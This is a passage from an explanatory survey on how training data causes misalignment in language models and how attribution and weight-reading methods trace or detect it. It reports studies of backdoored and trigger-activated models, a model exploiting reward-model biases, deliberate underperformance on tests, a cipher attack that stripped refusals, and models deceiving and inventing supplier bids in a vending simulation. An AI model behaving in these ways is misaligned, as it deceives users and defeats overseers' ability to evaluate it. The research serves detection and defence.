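The kind of task in the data may be a more useful feature. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made 12 harmful datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Someone who finds bad medical advice in a training set should therefore test the model's financial advice before its summaries of medical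 articles.

How far misalignment spreads also depends on what the base model has already learned. Askin and colleagues pretrained small models on an artificial language in which every task had two possible answers, one labelled misaligned. When they fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers in one subject, misalignment spread further to other subjects if the model had learned the task well. For the hardest task, the spread also grew from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

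The most important influence on a model is sometimes absent from the text of its training data. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token in a text, and the teacher need not have written that text. Askin and colleagues made two misaligned teachers by training one copy of Qwen3-14B on harmful medical tutoring and another on harmful sports summaries. They then swapped the teachers' written answers but kept the prompts the same.

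| Teacher that supplied the probabilities | Model that wrote the answers | Student's misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

Whether a student model became misaligned depended far more on the teacher's identity than on which model wrote the answers. Students picked up the teacher's misalignment even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only supplied the probabilities of their words, and removing misaligned answers from that text did not prevent it. A record of such a training run would need to name the teacher, because a reader could go through all the text without finding the cause.

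### Forecasts before and after training

Before training, there are no final weights to test, but the training data D and the base model's weights W₀ can provide up to I(B;D,W₀) bits of information about the future model's behaviour B. After an inspector has examined the trained model and obtained results S, the data can add at most I(B;D|S) bits, which can be zero even when I(B;D,W₀) is large.

GPT-5.6 Sol's guesses could help a developer decide whether to train on one of Ye and colleagues' datasets. After training, the developer could run the tests for all eight behaviours, which have fewer than 100 questions each, and would need the data only for ideas about what else to test.

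Before the expensive training begins, a developer can also fine-tune a small model on the same data to get some of the benefit of testing. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with Qwen3-1.7B, 82% also worked on Qwen3-14B, which is eight times larger. They did not measure how often a dataset that seems harmless in the small model has a side effect in the large one, which is what a developer relying on such a trial would most need to know.

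During training, developers can inspect the network at each checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to do this using directions for traits taken from the base model. At every checkpoint, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the network's average activity has moved in each direction, without reading the training data. Early warning can be very useful because, in most of the cases that Schreiber and Goldstein studied, stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the performance on the intended task.

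## Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Developers can avoid a fault they are already watching for by stopping a training run early. When they find a fault in a finished model, they usually want to know which part of the training caused it, so that the next model won't have it. Training-data attribution means estimating how a model's behaviour would change if particular training examples were missing or counted for less.

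The direct way to find out is to remove an example, train again and compare the two models. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the result as

τ = f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ),

where θ stands for the weights after training on everything, θ₋ᵢ for the weights after training without example i, and f for a number that measures some behaviour, such as the loss on a test question. Doing this for each of the 6,000 insecure coding examples in the original experiment on emergent misalignment would take 6,000 extra fine-tuning runs. For a pretraining set it is out of the question, so researchers estimate τ instead.

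Even a perfect reading of the weights would not show how a network would have behaved without a particular training example. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its training data. After training on 4 and then 10, the weight is 6. After training on 12 alone, it is also 6. The two networks behave identically, but without its first training number, the first would have ended at 5 and the second at 0. Training history therefore gives someone who already has the weights new information about how the network would have turned out with different training, but the weights still determine how the existing network behaves.

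### Influence functions

An influence function estimates τ from the data and one set of final weights. Let example i count 1 + ε times in training, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = −1 removes the example. With n examples, training then minimises

L(θ) + (ε/n)ℓᵢ(θ),

where L is the average loss and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇L(θ) + (ε/n)∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0.

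Changing ε slightly moves the minimum. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 shows how far:

H(dθ/dε) + (1/n)∇ℓᵢ = 0, so dθ/dε = −(1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting ε = −1 gives the estimated shift in the weights when the example is missing, and the chain rule turns this into a change in behaviour:

Δθ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

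Δf ≈ (1/n)∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

An example therefore has a large influence if it strongly changes the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour, especially if the loss is shallow in that direction, so that little else constrains the weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². If it trains on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the weight settles at their mean, 4. H is 1, and the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will move the weight by −6/5 = −1.2. In fact the weight moves to 2.5, the mean of the other four numbers, which is a shift of −1.5. The estimate is too small because the formula scales up the effect of a tiny reduction in the importance of the 10, while each further reduction moves the mean a little more than the last. In this model the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with 1,000 numbers it would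 be 0.1% too small.

If the behaviour of interest is θ², its slope at θ = 4 is 8, and the chain rule predicts a change of 8 × −1.2 = −9.6. The real change is from 16 to 6.25, or −9.75. The prediction is closer than the first estimate because two errors partly cancel.

### Why the formula struggles with large networks

One difficulty is that the Hessian of OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights, would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, treats layers separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.

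With a better approximation, the formula would still assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. As Bae and colleagues explain, neither assumption is realistic for neural networks. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and many different sets of weights can fit the same data. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse.

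The formula also ignores the order of the data. For the network that trained on 4, then 10, and ended at 6, it predicts that removing the 4 would move the weight by (6 − 4)/2 = +1. The real change is −1. The formula gets the direction wrong because it treats 6 as the minimum of the loss, but the minimum is at 7.

The same problem arises when a model goes through pretraining and then fine-tuning. Applying the formula to both datasets together assumes that the final weights are the best ones for both, but the model may have forgotten much of what it learned in pretraining.

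### Following the training path

Other methods follow an example's effect through the training run. This is called unrolling. For plain gradient descent with one example per step, the effect on the weights changes at each step according to

dθ(t+1)/dε = (I − ηHₜ)dθ(t)/dε − η∇ℓᵢ(θₜ).

I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss at step t. The last term applies only at steps that use example i. At all other steps, the example's earlier effect carries forward and usually shrinks.

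In the small network, η is ½ and H is 1. The first step uses the 4, whose gradient is −4, so dθ/dε becomes 2. The second step uses the 10 and halves dθ/dε to 1. Setting ε = −1 then gives a change of −1, which is exactly correct because the loss is simple and the 4 appears only once.

The recursion also shows how long an example's effect can last. In a direction where ηH is 0.1, each later step removes a tenth of the remaining effect, so about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. In a perfectly flat direction, the effect lasts for the rest of training.

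For OPEN-1B, storing everything this calculation uses would mean keeping 80,957 copies of the weights and the optimizer's memory, or about 1.6 million gigabytes at four bytes per number. Bae and colleagues designed a method called SOURCE that reduces this by dividing the run into a few segments. It needs only a handful of checkpoints, and they used six in their experiments. Within each segment, SOURCE treats the typical gradients and curvature as constant. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that it also treats them as independent of each other.

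The many steps of a segment then add up to a geometric series. In a direction with curvature h, a segment of K steps contributes

(1/n)[1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ]h⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

to the shift caused by removing example i. This is the influence function multiplied by the factor in square brackets. If ηh is 0.01, the factor is 0.63 after 100 steps and almost exactly 1 after 1,000. So the two methods agree about directions in which training has had time to settle, and SOURCE gives smaller estimates elsewhere. It also lets the effect of an early segment shrink during later ones, which is how it can deal with fine-tuning after pretraining.

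*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by computing the derivative through the whole training run. It works backwards from the final weights to the start, calculating at each step how much the behaviour depends on the weights and on each example in that step's batch. One backward pass scores every training example for one behaviour. The program saves only a few states and recomputes the others when needed.

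Tracing each behaviour takes about three to five times as much computing as training the model did. A developer could manage that for one strange answer but would struggle to do it for thousands. The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance should roughly double the effect of that change. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often get round this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot trace behaviour to the data from those steps.

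### What the path adds

Influence functions need the final weights and the training data, while unrolling also needs the path the weights took during training. Comparing the two methods' accuracy therefore gives some idea of how much knowing that path helps trace behaviour back to training examples.

The usual test of a tracing method is to remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and measure its loss on a test passage. Researchers repeat this many times with different parts removed, then calculate the rank correlation between the losses predicted by the method and the measured ones. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly by loss.

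When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training images from a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier methods about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times with parts of the data missing, and predicted its loss on 50 passages.

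| Method | Needed besides the data | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar, an influence function with compressed gradients | One checkpoint | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC influence function | One checkpoint | 0.26 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| MAGIC | The whole path | 0.98 |

Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in rank that each method captured, about 7% for EK-FAC and 97% for MAGIC. SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, closed only a small part of the gap between them.

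The gap probably overstates how much it helps to follow the training path, because EK-FAC also approximates the Hessian and would make errors even if all the assumptions held. The test also favours methods that follow the path. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting weights and the data order fixed because they want to know how one particular model would have turned out, so a method that ignores the order will miss whatever depends on it. Bae and colleagues ask how new runs would turn out on average, and retrain up to 100 times on each subset to smooth out differences between seeds. A method that predicted single models perfectly could also answer their question by averaging over seeds, but one that predicts only the average perfectly may still be wrong about any one model.

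MAGIC also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom raised the share of data left out from 1% to 20%, because a straight-line estimate gets worse further from the original run. It therefore shouldn't be trusted to predict what would happen if an entire training stage were left out.

The method works on larger models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion weights on text related to biosecurity and used MAGIC to score each token's influence. When they removed the most influential 10% of tokens and retrained the model, its loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This confirms that the scores can identify training data that affects what a model knows, though the experiment did not test how the model tends to act.

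Few outsiders can use these methods on pretraining. The developers of Llama and Qwen publish final weights but not intermediate checkpoints, so users can unroll only their own fine-tuning, as Quirke and colleagues point out. Most attribution experiments on misalignment have used only a single checkpoint.

### Bad advice with unequal effects

A disposition is harder to trace than the loss on a passage, because the methods need a measure f with a gradient, and "gives hostile answers" doesn't have one. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) get around this by having the misaligned model answer each of 44 questions ten times. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers subtract the average score for that question, so answers with scores of 8, 8, 2 and 2 would count as +3, +3, −3 and −3. They then weight each answer's gradient by this number, so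 the result reflects the differences between bad and good answers rather than what they share, such as being in English.

Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, scored every piece, and trained again without some of them. They repeated each experiment with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
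|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, but removing the worst fifth of the data did not fix the model (third row). Most of the misalignment remained because the rest of the advice was bad too. The differences were larger when the researchers trained on only 5% of the data. One selection produced up to 60% misaligned answers, and another produced 20%.

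Some of this difference comes from how well the model learned the narrow task. Training only on the least influential 20% of examples also reduced bad career advice, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

How harmful an example looked was a poor predictor of its effect on misalignment. The researchers also ranked the advice with WildGuard, a model that detects harmful text, but removing the 20% it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. In a separate mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made noticeably more mistakes. Yet filtering the mixture with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering it with WildGuard.

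Paulo and colleagues repeated the work with models from the Qwen and Llama families. An example's score depended on the model as well as on the advice. Scores from one model still helped to filter data for another, but each model's own scores worked best, so a published list of dangerous examples would not work equally well for every developer.

Kowal and colleagues, whose persona scores are a cheap way to screen data before training, also developed a more exact method called Concept Influence. It measures an example's influence on a trait instead of on a particular answer. If v is the persona vector for the trait and a(x) is the model's internal activity on a test prompt x, they use

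f = v · a(x)

in the influence function. The reason is that an answer contains much besides the trait. One model fine-tuned on extreme opinions was asked about revenge, and its answer described buying a weapon from a seller who "only" required proof of identity. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cookery. Concept Influence traced it to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

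In the researchers' filtering tests, Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, and took about the same time. With insecure code, training on the full mixture of good and bad examples gave the model an evil score of only about 1 out of 100. Training on only the most influential examples raised the score roughly tenfold. Diluting bad data can evidently hide how strong its effect would be on its own.

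### Large gradients and repeated facts

All these experiments include retraining, which is slow but unlikely to mislead. A weaker test is to plant a behaviour and check whether a method finds the training examples that produced it. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, shows how misleading this weaker test can be in reinforcement learning and provides a set of controls called BehaviorTrace.

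Nautiyal trained a small Qwen model on ten examples of answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and during the first 200, some answers containing QZXBT received a bonus. In closely matched earlier runs, leaving out the answers with a bonus had lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out random answers had no effect. So the bonus strengthened the habit, and a good tracing method should find the answers that received it.

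Several standard methods seemed to trace the behaviour back to training examples. Between 38% and 42% of the answers they picked had received the bonus, compared with about 9% of random picks. But Nautiyal also ranked the answers by gradient size alone, without specifying a behaviour to look for. This ranking did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and it matched or beat the best standard method with two of three seeds.

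This result comes from the training algorithm, which compares four answers to the same prompt and strengthens the better ones. If all four receive the same reward, the gradient is zero. The bonus made rewards differ, so a large gradient only showed that the model had learned something at that step. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was within about three percentage points of chance. In this part of the experiment, all the answers in a step shared one gradient, so no method could have done much better.

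Computing a separate gradient for each answer gave inconclusive results. An answer's fluency, as measured by the model, predicted whether it contained QZXBT at least as well as any gradient method did. After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the direction of the gradient ranked an answer with the word above one without it in 49%, 62% and 63% of comparisons for the three seeds, where chance is 50%. With new answers from the second model, its 62% fell to 53%, so the conclusion from a single run would have depended heavily on the seed and the answers sampled.

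One result held for all three seeds. The gradient from the tokens of QZXBT alone pointed partly in the expected direction, provided that Nautiyal took this direction from real answers and not from an artificial answer that began with the word.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, also found that the useful evidence is in a few tokens. Their Controlled Attribution Benchmark uses invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so the researchers know which documents a model could have learned them from. They vary how many documents contain each fact and add distractors that resemble the test question but concern something else.

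A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Distractors reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. SOURCE and TracIn, which use several checkpoints, never found more than about 35% of the documents, so following part of the training path did not solve this problem. Keyword search did well throughout because the function names were unusual words.

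Part of the trouble is that a model learns little from a token it already predicts confidently. If p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)]).

If a model assigns a training token probability p, the gradient of log p is 1 − p times the gradient of the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the log-probability gradient is therefore a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, even if the token states the fact in question. Averaging over a long document weakens the token's contribution further. In one test of a simple gradient method, Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%. Using the log-odds gradient also improved predictions about retraining on a separate collection of facts.

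Repetition also makes it unclear what attribution should measure. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each has almost no influence by the retraining definition, even though together they are the whole reason why the model learned it. The same problem arises when thousands of examples of bad advice teach the same lesson.

Different attribution methods can give different lists of influential training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of evidence, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately about which documents mattered, but methods that used different kinds agreed little. To judge a list of "the most influential examples", a developer needs to know which method produced it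 and whether anyone retrained the model without those examples.

### Goblins and vending machines

Companies investigating their own models have evidence besides gradients. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for the cause of a harmless habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin", mostly in odd metaphors. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.4.

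The first clue was that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why mentions of goblins were also spreading elsewhere.

OpenAI then used the training record to compare how each reward signal had scored answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As training went on, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present. Some of the model's answers also went into later fine-tuning data, which could spread the habit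 further.

This is good evidence, though OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only that reward removed. It retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to prevent goblin references.

The second case is the business-skills training that Anthropic linked to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, the training also covered resisting hostile agents. Anthropic says this training "inadvertently contributed" to misaligned behaviour and that the company removed it for Opus 4.8.

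The change lowered earnings in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. At maximum effort, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At high effort, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 did not show Opus 4.7's misaligned behaviour in the simulation, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

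Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in many other ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the business training. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the simulation's operator, Andon Labs, describes deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, an improvement in Opus 4.8, and a step back in Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record in the simulation while inventing bids from suppliers and breaking truces. Unless all these models had the same business training, something else can produce similar behaviour. Anthropic says only that the business training contributed, which leaves room for other causes.

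### Explaining a known behaviour and predicting an unknown one

In both cases someone noticed the behaviour and then looked for its cause. The mathematics requires the same order, since every formula for influence contains f, and a developer has to choose a behaviour before calculating influence.

Another limit of Paulo and colleagues' way of measuring misalignment is that it works only when the sample includes both good and bad answers. If a model never shows a trait in the sample, all its answers get the same score, and subtracting the average leaves zero for each. The gradient is then zero, and every training example appears to have no influence. Plain questions about friendship would give this result for the model trained on the documents about Ducky.

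An inspector who already suspected that the model was hostile to friendship could write a hostile answer and trace which training documents made the model more or less likely to give it. If the Ducky documents ranked near the top, the inspector would discover the rubber-duck style and could try it on the model. Attribution would then help predict where a hidden trait appears, provided the inspector already suspected what the trait was. None of these experiments tested such a search, and the results on repetition and distractors suggest it could easily fail.

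Attribution can also forecast how a known behaviour will change in a model that nobody has trained yet. For example, MAGIC's scores predict the change in a test loss, and a developer can use them to choose which data to drop. But the forecast is about the next model, and the developer can measure the current model's loss directly.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation added "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" to the list of suspicious words, though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Once OpenAI knew about the goblins, the training record helped it find related habits that nobody had complained about. Someone without the record could have looked for these habits by counting mentions of creatures in the model's answers, but would first have needed a reason to do so.

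## Reading training history from the weights

OpenAI could search its own fine-tuning data for mentions of creatures. An outsider with only the finished model may still be able to reconstruct part of its training history from the weights. Any history they recover this way counts as information from the weights, so a separate training record can add only what they couldn't recover.

### Topics and proportions

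A method called WARP estimates how much of a fine-tuning dataset came from each of several known sources. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, start from the fine-tuned model, its base model and some sample texts from each source. The method has three stages:

1. Blend the two sets of weights at 15 points on the way from the base model to the fine-tuned one. The blends stand in for checkpoints that the developer never published.
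2. At each blend, work out which way training on each sample text would push the weights, and score how far that push points towards the fine-tuned model.
3. Average the scores by source and turn the averages into proportions, either with a fixed formula or with a small network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

The score in the second stage is

m = (−g · v)/‖v‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the sample text and v is the step from the blend to the fine-tuned weights. Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5. A news article that would push the weights by (1, 1) scores 7/5 = 1.4, and a restaurant review that would push them by (1, −1) scores −1/5 = −0.2. The fine-tuning data then probably contained more news than reviews.

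The researchers tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned on 40 known mixtures from each of four text collections. The "sources" were categories within a collection, such as news topics. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between a category's true and estimated share. If the true shares are 50%, 30%, 20% and 0% and the estimates are 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%, the error is 0.05. The best version of WARP had an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small. Guessing equal shares every time, without examining the model, gave an error of 0.154, so WARP removed only about a third of that error for GPT-2 Small.

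A simpler method classifies a sample text as training data if its loss fell sharply between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Its average errors were 0.063 and 0.141. WARP did better on average, but the simpler method was more accurate in four of the eight combinations of model and text collection. The simpler method had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers tuned its cut-off to detect training texts as accurately as possible.

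WARP's errors rose to 0.074 and 0.121 when the researchers replaced the blends with checkpoints saved during training, so a fuller record would not have helped this method. The researchers suspect that the real training path is too noisy.

WARP can only divide the data among the sources on the inspector's list. It would not reveal a thousand documents about Ducky unless the list included rubber ducks as a category.

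Another method needs no list. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. They recorded the activity h in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference over all the texts:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning).

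δ was related to the fine-tuning data even though the web texts were not. The researchers looked up which words the model associates with δ, and they added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered unrelated requests. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the associated words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the altered model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

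Another model was trained only on sequences of numbers and developed a preference for cats through subliminal learning, which Ye and colleagues also used. Its joke was about cat coffee. The training data never mentioned cats, so in this case the trace left in the weights was easier to interpret than the data.

To measure how useful the traces are, the researchers gave them to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With the traces and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent with 50 questions and no traces did so for 39%. Specific details were harder to identify, and the agent with the traces got a high grade for detail on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

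### The order of the data

Models can also retain traces of when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned a small Llama model on six datasets in turn, each containing questions and answers about different famous people. They replaced the people's names with random strings or with phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse". After training, they asked the model a new kind of question about every name and recorded its internal activity. When they projected the average activity for each dataset onto a suitable two-dimensional plane, the six points fell almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

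The researchers could also distinguish single names. They trained a linear classifier on some of the names from the first and last datasets and tested it on the others. It told early names from late ones with over 90% accuracy for random strings and about 80% for phrases. When they mixed the data from the start, leaving no order to find, accuracy was 50%, which is chance.

The trace mainly shows how recently the model was trained on something. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets, that dataset moved to the recent end of the line. Longer training on a dataset also moved it in that direction, so an inspector could mistake heavy training on a subject for late training. The trace fades slowly. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the classifier was still correct about 63% of the time for random strings.

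Such a trace might help with models like those of Bruijns and colleagues, which trained on the same sentences in different orders and later followed the rules to different degrees. But the classifier has to learn from names whose place in the order is already known, and an inspector without a training record has none. The inspector may be able to supply them by fine-tuning the model on two datasets of their own, then use the direction from the first to the second to date what the model learned earlier. The direction of the line was similar in separate training runs, and the direction from the fifth dataset to the sixth also put the earlier ones in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this method might reveal the order of pretraining data, but leave it to future work.

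### Models that report their own changes

An inspector can train the model to say what has changed, rather than interpreting numbers. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call their version of this Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each of which mentioned a certain topic only when a message began with a certain three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of the copies. Adding the adapter to any of these copies was supposed to make it say which topic it had been trained on when asked.

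On the 100 remaining copies of Qwen3-4B, answers to the same question scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, on a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in the adapter's training.

The hidden-topic adapter failed on other kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that models had learned. This second adapter scored 4.22 on news stories but only 1.22 on hidden topics, and the hidden-topic adapter did equally badly on news stories.

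The researchers also trained an adapter to name the trigger code instead of the topic, but it was right for none of the 100 test copies. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the trigger may be a harder kind of problem, and compare it to a program that prints "yes" only for a secret password, which it stores in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes" but not what to type. A training record that contained the trigger would therefore still help an inspector who already knew the hidden behaviour.

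In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much wider generalisation by using larger models and more varied training examples. One test used nine models they had trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training data for such an attack looks harmless or meaningless, so reading it might reveal nothing. An AI system condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses per attempt, and in 57.8% of attempts one of the guesses correctly described the loss of refusals, although the reports never mentioned the cipher.

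A second test bears more directly on goals. Other researchers had built a language model that exploits the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Its 52 separate habits all served the aim of getting high scores. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the aim. This may be partly because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report only one behaviour per model.

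The adapter also raises false alarms. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of its reports described this kind of behaviour, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform deliberately.

### The base model as a piece of history

Most of these methods use more than the finished weights. WARP and the activation differences need the weights from before fine-tuning, and a self-report adapter works only on models that share a base model with its training examples. That base model is an earlier stage of the training history. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a fine-tuned model can do without running its base model or using its training data, but it takes adapters as input, which are already the difference from the base.

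Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, measured how much the reference contributes. They trained networks to predict, from one layer of a fine-tuned image model, which categories of image the model had trained on. In some versions they first subtracted something from the layer's weights, a method they call displacement probing. The table shows prediction accuracy for four model families.

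| Family | Nothing subtracted | Random numbers | Base model | Average of the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.1% | 91.2% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| SupViT | 92.4% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| MAE | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| DINO | 77.9% | 76.8% | 77.9% | 77.8% |

For ResNet, subtracting the base model removed almost two-thirds of the errors. For DINO it made no difference.

Subtracting the base weights W₀ from the finished weights W can make the differences between models in a family easier to find, though it adds no information about them. Every model in the family has the same W₀, so W and W − W₀ determine each other. If two models have weights of 1000.2 and 1000.3 where the base weight is 1000, a reader with limited precision will distinguish them more easily as 0.2 and 0.3.

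The last column of the table shows that an inspector can do without the base model if they have enough of its other descendants. They need to know which models belong to the same family, but they may be able to work that out. An ordinary clustering program sorted 2,988 models into their three families without error, using only the weights of one layer. Sorting mistakes would matter, because in a version that also fine-tuned the reference during training, replacing 10% of a family with similar models from other families reduced accuracy by 3.6 to 5.3 points. All of these were image models of moderate size, and Shin and colleagues leave training in several stages to future work.

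Comparing a model with its base doesn't reveal anything the base model already did. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two hidden behaviours. When they added the behaviours to a model after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of the self-reports mentioned them. When the model already had the behaviours before they trained the adapter on it, the figures were 8% and 10%. A buyer who compares a fine-tuned model with its base could easily miss a fault from pretraining.

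Even with the right reference, detecting a backdoor depends on what the reader examines. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 updates that contained a backdoor and none of 80 clean ones, but it also flagged none of 48 adapters that contained a backdoor. Those adapters changed only the attention layers, and one of the summary's main tables covered different layers. When given a comparison of the models' outputs instead, the same reader flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones.

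### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

Nearly all the models in these experiments had just finished training on one narrow subject, which probably makes their history unusually easy to recover. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely whatever the input.

They tested this by removing the lean, replacing the fine-tuned model's activity in the direction of δ with the original model's and leaving the rest alone. Loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models they tried. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, as one would expect if the lean were useful only for the narrow data.

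In mixed data, a permanent bias towards cakes worsens predictions on every text about something else. When the researchers added one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the broad subject. This may partly be because the models had learned less. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with very little added web text, but it also absorbed the false facts in the documents less well.

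The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no readable trace. Later narrow fine-tuning remained readable even when the researchers compared the final model with the base model. A short, narrow stage at the end can apparently mask a much longer and more varied one.

A company's released model has usually gone through several stages of mixed training, so success on narrow experimental models is weak evidence of how much of its history an inspector could recover. Dispositions can remain after their traces fade, since Ducky's hidden trait survived training that mixed in ordinary web text.

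### Finding hidden behaviours

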